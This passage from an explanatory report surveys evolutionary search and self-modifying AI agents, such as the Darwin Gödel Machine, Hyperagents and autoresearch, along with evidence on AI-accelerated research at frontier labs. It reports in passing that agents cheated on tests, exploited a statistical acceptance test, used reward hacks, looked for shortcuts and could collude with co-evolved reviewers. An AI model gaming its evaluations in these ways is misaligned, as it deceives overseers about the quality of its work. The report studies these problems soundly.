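OpenEvolve beat independent sampling on two of the three problems. It might have done better with more room, since its prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off. Evolution therefore had some advantage over sampling at a budget far larger than $20, but not a consistent one. TTT-Discover beat both methods on every problem. It also beat AlphaEvolve's best results on the first two problems, but not on the third, where AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610.

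The gap between TTT-Discover and independent sampling was much larger on a kernel used in predicting protein structures. On one type of chip, TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because independent sampling lacks both the training and the archive. In a second kernel competition, TTT-Discover did much better than independent sampling but did not beat the best human entry.

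TTT-Discover combines an archive with gradient descent, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. It does suggest that a search with fixed weights leaves unused a good deal of information from failed attempts, which the model could learn from.

### What limits these searches?

The method works only where a computer can score each candidate without too much computing. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate practical, which adds up to hundreds of thousands of hours for a search that tries thousands of candidates. A hundred hours is enough to time a kernel or train a small network, but a search cannot use a full frontier training run as one trial. The method also cannot be used when a person has to carry out an experiment to test each candidate.

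Scores must also be reliable, or the search will select candidates that scored well by chance. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and code that turn a model into an agent. Lange and colleagues had reported that a scaffold they evolved for competition mathematics beat majority voting, which means asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. In their scaffold, three "experts" answer, reviewers criticise the answers and an "editor" combines them. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the tests more often, the scaffolds from every automated search did worse than majority voting.

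The original searches had tested each scaffold only three times on 30 questions. Given the noise that Gideoni and colleagues measured, the top scorer among 50 equally good scaffolds would appear an estimated five points better than it was. More careful testing fixed much of this problem, and even independent sampling then found a scaffold about as good as a ten-way vote. Agents that rewrite their own code would have the same problem if they chose their changes using a few noisy tests.

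Programs can also fit the visible tests too closely. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from coding contests on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. In one contest, ShinkaEvolve's score on the visible tests rose while its rating on the hidden ones fell by 1,610 points. Google's scheduling rule was a safer use of the method because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already judged suitable. A flaw in the rule could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

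Evolving prompts and programs still requires a lot of human work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically provides the evaluator, and that a good one can take a long time to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

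The results also depend on the underlying model. AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a small model, and TTT-Discover's bound on the first autocorrelation inequality was weaker with Qwen3-8B than with gpt-oss-120b. Most of the controlled comparisons used models from 2025, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Stronger models write better programs with or without evolution, so it is unclear whether evolution's advantage will grow or shrink as they improve.

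A better model can make tuning prompts and scaffolds unnecessary. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.9 on the six tasks with prompts GEPA evolved for it. The stronger GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0 with the original prompts, so switching models would have helped nearly as much as the search. In competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.3 with the original prompt, far above the 32.0 Qwen3-8B scored with an evolved one. On HotpotQA it scored only 38.0 to Qwen3-8B's 62.3, presumably because the original prompt did not explain what the task required. Evolved prompts also remained useful after a change of model. Those evolved for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 mini itself. Instructions that make up for poor reasoning are likely to become obsolete quickly, while information about a particular task should last longer.

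Evolved programs depend less than evolved prompts on the model that wrote them. For example, a faster kernel remains useful after a new version of Gemini comes out, until the hardware changes or somebody finds a better one.

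## Do archives of self-modifying agents keep improving?

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, but its own search procedure stays the same during a run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving programs are coding agents, and each agent writes its own successors. If better agents also write better successors, each gain could make the next one easier. Several teams have tested whether this happens.

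### From proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that searches for mathematical proofs about its own code and rewrites itself whenever it proves that a change would raise its expected long-term reward. In practice, nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool, which might help one coding agent and confuse another. The paper therefore replaces proof with experiment, making each change, running the new agent on a benchmark and recording its score.

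Each agent consists of Python code around a language model. The first had a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The archive starts with this agent alone, and the system repeats four steps:

1. Draw a parent at random from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Show the parent the logs of its own test attempts and ask it to propose one new feature.
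3. Give the proposal back to the parent as a programming task, with its own code as the project to edit. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The draw for the next parent favours agents with few children, much as ShinkaEvolve's does. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a simple version that divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. Under this rule, an agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has no children is three times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50% and has four.

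As in AlphaEvolve, each child first gets a quick test, here 10 tasks, and only the promising ones get more. The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children never change.

### What 80 new agents achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower score on the full benchmark suggests that the search partly selected agents that were lucky on those 50 tasks or suited to them.

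Most of the changes were ones a programmer might have made. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace one piece of text at a time, and attempt a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

The full system beat two versions that each lacked one part of the design, on both benchmarks. In the first, the initial agent wrote every change, so improved agents made none of the edits. Its scores rose early and then levelled off. The second kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad edit handicapped all later versions.

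The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the first agent on SWE-bench by only 4.5 points. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

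The SWE-bench gain looks larger than it was because the starting agent was weak. Anthropic had already reported 49% for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with its own simple scaffold, which, like the starting agent, consisted of a prompt, a command tool and an editing tool. The test sets differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the rise from 20% to 50% was probably performance the model could already reach with a simple scaffold.

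### Does a better coder produce better successors?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself, because self-editing is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) checked this by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their best descendants. The score the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to choose parents correlated with that success at only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot.

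Their alternative judges an agent by its whole clade, which means the agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{clade score}=\frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests attempted by the clade}}.$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses the next parent using the test results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 20 of 60 each, while agent B passes 24 of 60 and its two children pass 33 of 60 each. A has the better individual score, but its clade has passed 39% of its tests and B's has passed 50%, so the method would usually choose B. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade, given the results so far, and picks the highest. A clade with few tests has a wider range of plausible rates, so it can still be picked even if its pass rate is lower.

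The clade score had correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 with descendants' success when agents with more tests were given more weight. Without that weighting, its advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.406. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of each clade's eventual best agent would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, assuming among other things that proofs use no resources and tests are repeatable. A pass rate from a few dozen tests provides much less information than such perfect knowledge would.

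In a direct comparison from the same starting agent, with 800 test attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in time, using 517 processor-hours against 1,231, although some of that saving came from running edits and tests in parallel.

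*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a search for new reinforcement learning algorithms. The search kept three parents in each round, and in 11 of 21 rounds the best later descendant came from a parent other than the highest-scoring one. In one round, a parent that scored 44.2 led to a descendant at 52.5, while the descendants of a parent at 47.3 peaked at 48.4. If scores carried no information, we would expect this to happen in about 14 of the 21 rounds, so current scores are a guide to future success, but a weak one.

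An agent's descendants may perform well because they inherited good code, rather than because the agent is good at making improvements. To tell which, researchers have to give different agents the same program to improve.

### Testing the improver by itself

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of the evidence for self-improvement claims, distinguishes a better system from a better improver. A same-start test gives an earlier and a later improver identical programs to improve and compares the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested differently, against a fixed editor. That test showed that letting the editor change is useful, but not that later editors are better, since a changing editor might help just by trying a wider range of edits.

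The best same-start test comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine also led by Jenny Zhang. The Darwin Gödel Machine turns test logs into proposals using fixed instructions that people wrote for coding. *Hyperagents* made that step editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

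The team evolved hyperagents on two tasks outside coding, predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. On new test cases, the hyperagents' median accuracy at predicting acceptance was 0.710, compared with 0.0 for the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.590 for a version that people had adapted to the task. The difference from the adapted version was not statistically significant, so self-editing did roughly as well as human adaptation. Removing the archive brought the median back to 0.0.

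The researchers then applied the evolved programs to a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to improve a grading agent.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The evolved meta agents were clearly better at making improvements than the original. They had given themselves a record of scores across versions and a memory of what earlier changes had done, both useful for almost any job. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine showed no gain in the same test.

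The original meta agent was easy to beat, however. The first grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the original meta agent failed to fix the format in 50 attempts. Longer runs also removed most of the advantage. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 attempts, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Experience sped up the search, but there is little sign that it raised the score the search could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

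Other same-start tests have had mixed results. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, an earlier system called STOP produced a better improver when it used GPT-4 but not when it used the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The AIDE² experiment compared two agents as improvers, one discovered by search and one engineered by people. Over three runs each, they finished at 0.780 and 0.782, which the experimenters called inconclusive. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting such results against the tokens, tests and computing time used, which would show whether an improver wins only by using more of these resources.

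### Why searches stall, and whether new tests help

Long searches often stop finding better agents. *Organon* (2026) describes a self-improving search agent that set no new record in the last 23 attempts of one run. The agent attributed this to its own earlier instruction to make large structural changes. A fixed test can also limit a search, because it barely distinguishes better agents from worse ones once most of them pass. Agents can learn to cheat on the test too, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did in a side experiment.

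The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the evaluators along with the agents. It is named after the hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. In a version for software, each member of the archive contains both a coder and a code reviewer. The reviewer grades the coders' work, and the search uses these grades alongside the results of ordinary tests.

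The search runs in epochs, each with one fixed reviewer, so that scores within an epoch are comparable. At the end of an epoch, the system tests possible replacements on code changes whose correct verdict is known. If a replacement beats the current reviewer, it takes over, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. Testing against known verdicts makes it harder for coders and reviewers to drift into approving each other's bad work.

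On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks with GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. A search that chose parents by the Huxley method but kept its evaluator fixed reached 75.0%. The two searches were level at first, but the one with the fixed evaluator stopped finding better coders while the other continued to find them. This is the clearest evidence that a changing evaluator can postpone a plateau. However, the held-out set was probably small, because every published score for the evolved coders is a multiple of 1/28, so a few tasks may account for the difference.

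The results are less convincing where no objective test exists. For mathematical proofs, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of AI graders, ahead of 4.07 for a prover designed by people. However, one of the graders had evolved in the same system. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved paper writer raised its acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but its reviewers were also AI.

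### Training the model on what the search finds

All these systems leave the language model fixed, so they can only find better ways of using abilities it already has. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, also update the model. Their method, MASS, has one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters do the tasks, judge the results and design the workflows. A workflow here is a set of instructions for dividing a task among several copies of the model. Each cycle has three stages:

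1. For each training task, the model writes a workflow, runs it, compares the result with the best so far and writes a revised workflow. It keeps the winner.
2. The model runs each winning workflow 18 times and ranks the results. The best 15 runs become training data.
3. The researchers remove the workflow from the prompt and fine-tune the model to imitate those runs. The new model then takes over all three roles.

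Gradient descent trains the model to use the evolutionary search's discoveries without instructions. The model delegated work to a copy of itself in 1 of 110 attempts at ordinary tasks before training, and in 87 after two cycles. The next search can therefore build on the previous one's discoveries without needing them in its prompt. Developers already train models on selected examples of the models' own work, so they could add such a search fairly easily.

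After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high as before on four research benchmarks. That measure can rise because answers get better or because they get shorter. On MLR-Bench, the score itself rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On DSBench, it went from 0.473 to 0.482, well within the noise, so nearly all the gain in score per token there came from shorter outputs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

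The model also became a better judge and a better workflow designer, although the researchers had trained it only on doing tasks. Its verdicts agreed with those of stronger models 93% of the time, up from 73%. After one cycle, its workflows beat those of the original model in 64% of comparisons, even when the original model carried out both, which is direct evidence that it had become better at making improvements. The first new model beat the original in 53.9% of comparisons on three unseen tasks, and the second beat the first in 60.8%, so the gains did not shrink in the second cycle. Two cycles are too few to show whether this would continue.

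The contribution of the evolutionary part is harder to judge. Training on 29 million tokens from teams of copies gave a 68.3% win rate over the original model, while training on 42 million tokens from single agents gave 64.0%. This suggests that teams produce better training data, but this comparison did not test evolved workflows against ordinary ones.

Other researchers are working on the same connection. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) trains the models inside evolving workflows and reports gains of up to 7.41%, with the best results when several roles learn together. *RSI-Opt* (2026) uses an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's to search for better ways to train models. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model edits its own weights directly. It looked for the pattern of internal activity that appeared when it got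 stuck repeating a sentence, then changed some of its weights to weaken that pattern. One of its edits made it significantly more accurate on problems it had not seen.

### How do these gains compare with a better model?

Three of the experiments make it possible to compare an evolved scaffold with a stronger model or with more reasoning from the same one.

| Test | Basic scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Basic scaffold, stronger setting | Evolved scaffold, stronger setting |
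|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 3.7 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, unseen tasks: GPT-5 mini, then GPT-5 | 34.8% | 40.1% | – | 48.8% |
| DeepSWE: GPT-6 Astra at low effort, then high | 68.8% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 85.7% |

In the first row, the starting scaffold was so poor that a better model made no difference until the search had fixed it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, in the second row, began with a stronger agent. Its search added 5.3 points, and switching to the larger model added another 8.7.

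The DeepSWE results are the most relevant to current frontier models. Evolving the scaffold and letting the model reason for longer each added about 14 points, but doing both added only 17. At high reasoning effort, the evolved scaffold added 2.7 points, and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search scored 82.1%, slightly below the basic scaffold. Much of what the search found apparently substitutes for longer reasoning. It can still be valuable if it costs less, since the search is run once and longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

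Newer models have also surpassed the Darwin Gödel Machine's original result. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that Lee and colleagues trained solved 61.1% of SWE-bench Verified, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did with either Claude model. The Qwen model is small and open, and its extra training was on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

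## How much of today's frontier progress depends on evolutionary search?

Newer models have overtaken much of what evolutionary search added to older ones, but evolutionary search may have helped make the newer models. Companies reveal little about this. Most of the evidence comes from small public experiments and accounts of how researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI now work.

### What the leading companies disclose

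OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model, one of the strongest of 2026, to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's reasoning models to experiments in mid-2023. Those experiments made his team confident that they could scale up training pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

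Both accounts fit the sequence of pretraining and reinforcement learning that the K2-Horizon team documented in detail. But they are so brief that OpenAI could run evolutionary searches every day without contradicting them. Google has reported a small gain from one such search, in which AlphaEvolve found a kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Companies' silence is stronger evidence against some uses of evolution than others. To evolve a frontier model's weights from scratch, a company would have to go far beyond the very weak language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained that way. A company could have made such a breakthrough in secret, but OpenAI's own accounts suggest otherwise. Silence is much weaker evidence against searches over kernels, data mixes, learning rules or training tasks. Any large company could run these searches with existing technology and would have commercial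 reasons to hide the results, and outsiders would see only a somewhat better model.

Even invited outsiders can't publish the evidence that would settle this question. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the withheld items. Any evidence of a successful evolutionary search would probably be in material of that kind.

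### Autoresearch, a population of one

Coding agents have made the outer loop much easier to automate. *autoresearch* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, describes a minimal version that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published under the same name. An agent gets one file of training code for a small language model, a single GPU and five minutes per experiment. It changes the code, trains the model and measures the error in bits per byte. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

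This loop is evolution with a population of one. It follows nearly the same rule as the strict mutation process that Whitelam and colleagues studied, except that a language model, rather than a random number generator, proposes each change. The loop keeps no archive, so it discards any change that hurts by itself but would help in combination with another. The agent can recover such a change only if it has a record of the failure and a reason to try the change again.

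Natural 20's *karpathy just built a self improving ai research lab*, a newsletter item, reports that Karpathy's program runs about 100 experiments a night. Shopify's chief executive reportedly tried it on its first day and woke up to a 19% improvement, with a smaller model beating a larger one he had built by hand. It is hard to learn much from one such anecdote, because the size of the gain depends on how good the hand-built model was.

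The loop can also keep changes that scored well only by chance. Suppose 100 changes in a row have no effect, but each score varies slightly because the starting weights are random. The loop would still beat its previous best about four times, so it would keep about four useless changes. Its best recorded error would be about 2.5 standard deviations below the code's average error. Training each apparent winner several times would reduce this problem, but the loop could then try fewer ideas.

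### Recursive's many branches

The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has built a much more elaborate system. The company's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published in June, describes how the system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. The system follows many lines of research at once, combines promising branches, and checks apparent improvements for luck and reward hacking before accepting them. Recursive says the design draws on open-ended algorithms, and its chief executive, Richard Socher (2026), calls the approach evolution-inspired in a talk with the same title as the paper.

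| Task | Best earlier result | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Time to train a small model to a fixed error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Average score on 235 GPU kernels, where 1 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first task is Karpathy's. The earlier record came from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents collaborated. Before comparing results, Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the project's best entry and averaged that entry's score over ten random seeds. The project's recipe needed about 1.3 times as much training as Recursive's to match Karpathy's overnight result.

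The second task was the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already reduced the time from 45 minutes. They have made 83 record-setting contributions, according to slides published by AI Engineer (2026). The system cut another 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%, which Recursive describes as similar to or larger than recent human contributions. On the kernels, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated limit.

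Recursive also started the system from a much weaker baseline than Karpathy's code, a plain transformer with a standard optimiser. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly below the public project's best. The company concedes that the system may not have rediscovered the techniques independently, because its language models may already have learned many of them in training.

The best recipes combined many changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the training schedule. One of the biggest gains came from giving the attention layers more direct information about the last few tokens. Much of this resembles what people do on the same leaderboards.

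All three comparisons are with earlier records, so they don't show what the branching and recombination contribute. A fairer test would give the same language model the same computing time to pursue a single line of research, or several lines that never exchange anything. It is also uncertain how much of the improvement carries over to large models, as the Primer search showed, and five minutes on one GPU is far less compute than any frontier training run uses.

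### What a single agent can do

The closest thing to that missing comparison is an independent study of single agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 experiments with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT task that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each agent got the training script for a 124-million-parameter model, a rulebook and a machine with eight H200 chips, but no internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps to reach the target error, and the human record was 2,600.

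To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on random seeds it could not change. The average error had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect introduced these rules after agents in earlier experiments exploited the statistical test.

| Model and scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Length of best run in days | Gap to human record closed |
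|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models found similar ideas, such as limiting the size of updates or averaging the weights near the end of training, and the winning ingredients resembled published ones. The models differed much more in how they ran experiments. Weak models abandoned a family of ideas after one bad result, and Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalisation because of bugs in its code. Strong models repeated borderline experiments, returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and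 removed earlier additions that no longer helped.

For most models in the study, Prime Intellect itself selected among runs. It started at least three per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. If the differences follow a bell curve, the best of three runs should be about 40 steps better than an average run. Fable 5 gained another 284 steps by continuing to work after the selection.

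*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) covers a wider range of research. Yi and Gosai published the benchmark in December for the data company Scale AI. About 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks, including choosing training data, designing architectures and building evaluators. An agent starts with a working solution, gets up to 12 hours on an H100 chip, and submits an improvement that the organisers score on a hidden test. The score measures how much of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect result the agent closes. For example, an agent that starts with a solution that solves 11% of problems and raises this to 74% scores 71%.

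GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, while Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On the pretraining tasks, no model closed more than 6.2% on average. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, is not yet happening.

The 6.2% figure may be better than it sounds, because the perfect result is sometimes impossible. For example, no model can predict text with zero error. On a scale that ended at zero error, Recursive's record on the five-minute task would have closed only 2.8% of the gap, although it beat the combined efforts of a community. Even the improvement from the weak start would have closed only 12%. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing models than for judging how close they are to human researchers.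 GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9%, so its successor gained nearly five points within about a month.

### What has changed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Frontier progress seems to have sped up. METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4.

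METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though they were very unsure of that number. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much automated search has added. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI assistance supplies about 0.7 times the old rate, or 38% of the current rate. Evolutionary search can be only part of that, because AI assistance also includes ordinary coding, debugging and data analysis. The limit does not cover searches that were already helping before October 2025, because their effect would be in the old rate, and it is at least as uncertain as METR's figures.

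In an interview reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an Anthropic researcher said that coding up a single idea could once take two days, so the team left some experiments untried. Now that AI writes the code, the researcher said, they try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own figures, published in November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

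Interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights about pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with agents' low pretraining scores on RSI Bench, but agents are probably much more useful alongside expert colleagues than alone, and the tasks that matter at OpenAI probably differ from those on the benchmark. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement.

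### Evolution, or capable agents doing research?

An agent that changes a training recipe, tests it and keeps what works is doing evolutionary search in a loose sense that also covers a person tuning a recipe by hand. To find out what evolution contributes, researchers would need to vary the search method while keeping the agent the same, and then vary the agent while keeping the search method the same.

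Prime Intellect's study comes close to the second experiment. All the models had the same starting recipe, goal and acceptance test. If most of the progress came from trying changes and keeping the good ones, we would expect the weak models to get fairly far too, perhaps more slowly. They didn't, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. The scaffolds differed, which makes the comparison less clear, but changing Kimi K3's scaffold moved its best result by only 44 steps. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the models' skill as researchers.

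The records of what the agents did support this. At one point Kimi K3 tried SOAP, an alternative optimiser, and got an error of 4.79, against about 3.31 for the usual method. A simple evolutionary loop would have discarded SOAP at that point. Kimi K3 instead built a tiny artificial problem on which SOAP failed in the same way. It found that the updates were almost at right angles to the gradient, and traced this to a running average that the code carried over incorrectly when it changed coordinates. Fixing the bug reduced the error to 3.57, and Kimi K3 then dropped SOAP because it was still worse than the usual method.

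In another run, Kimi K3 used an evolutionary algorithm called differential evolution to tune Muon, the hand-designed optimiser in the starting recipe. Muon uses a formula with three constants to make the different components of an update roughly equal in size. The search found constants that, in theory, did this almost perfectly. But equalising the components more closely didn't improve real training, where the error rose slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289.

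Still, the best agents sometimes did what evolutionary researchers recommend. After Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful alone but useful together. Returning to an old idea late in the search saved 31 steps. Such ideas are stepping stones, and autoresearch's rule would have discarded them. A good agent can preserve them in its notes, without an archive or a formula for choosing parents. A system like Recursive's might preserve them more reliably and across many more branches, which would matter most in searches too long for one agent to track.

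The simple baselines that Gideoni and colleagues tested in program search support the same conclusion. The public evidence suggests that AI agents contribute a good deal to frontier progress and that evolutionary search, as a distinct technique, contributes much less. Without it, the leading companies would probably lose some efficiency in kernels and similar components, but engineers or ordinary agents could recover most of that. The main uncertainty is what companies have kept private, since a single valuable discovery about pretraining could change the answer.

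More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers have daily peaks averaging at least four agents at a time, according to The Rundown AI. Using four agents at once is a small evolutionary step if they write rival versions of one component and the researcher keeps the best, but it is just delegation if they work on separate jobs. OpenAI's usage figures count both the same way.

### Is a laboratory itself a selection process?

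Some people would say this comparison is too narrow, because an AI company is itself an evolutionary system. Its researchers have many ideas, test some in small training runs and try the most successful ones in larger runs. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training, and continue from the good ones. The next model inherits most of the previous one's recipe.

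This process fits Lewontin's conditions for evolution fairly well. Recipes vary, new ones resemble those they came from, and successful ones lead to more new ones, often at other companies too. It is also a more accurate picture of self-improvement than one program rewriting itself. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that AI will advance through an orchestrated process rather than a single intelligence improving itself.

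The description helps explain why saving researchers' time doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Brinsa reports that in informal polls METR saw, Anthropic staff guessed on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Yet METR estimated that the models' rate of improvement had only about doubled. Suppose the effects of new ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero, and a team can use only the best one, as when it chooses an optimiser. The best of 10 ideas will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 120 about 2.6. Twelve times as many trials therefore make the gain about 1.7 times as large.

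That figure is close to METR's by coincidence, and improvements that work together can add up much faster. But the example shows why selection alone has diminishing returns. Chips are another limit, since an agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes and then wait days for the training run. Better scoring also helps, because if small runs are a poor guide to large ones, testing more ideas mostly produces more false winners.

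The evolutionary description is less useful for explaining where good ideas come from. Researchers have theories about why training fails, and they choose experiments to test those theories rather than varying recipes at random. An experiment that makes the model worse can be very valuable if it reveals a mistake, but selection on scores would discard it.

People also make the largest selection decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. If this kind of selection makes OpenAI an evolutionary system, all its progress depends on evolution, including what it achieved before agents could write code. The same would be true of a drug company, or of a restaurant that drops unpopular dishes. This description may well be true, but it doesn't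 help a company decide whether to spend money on an archive-based search system or on its researchers.

### The money behind the explicit bet

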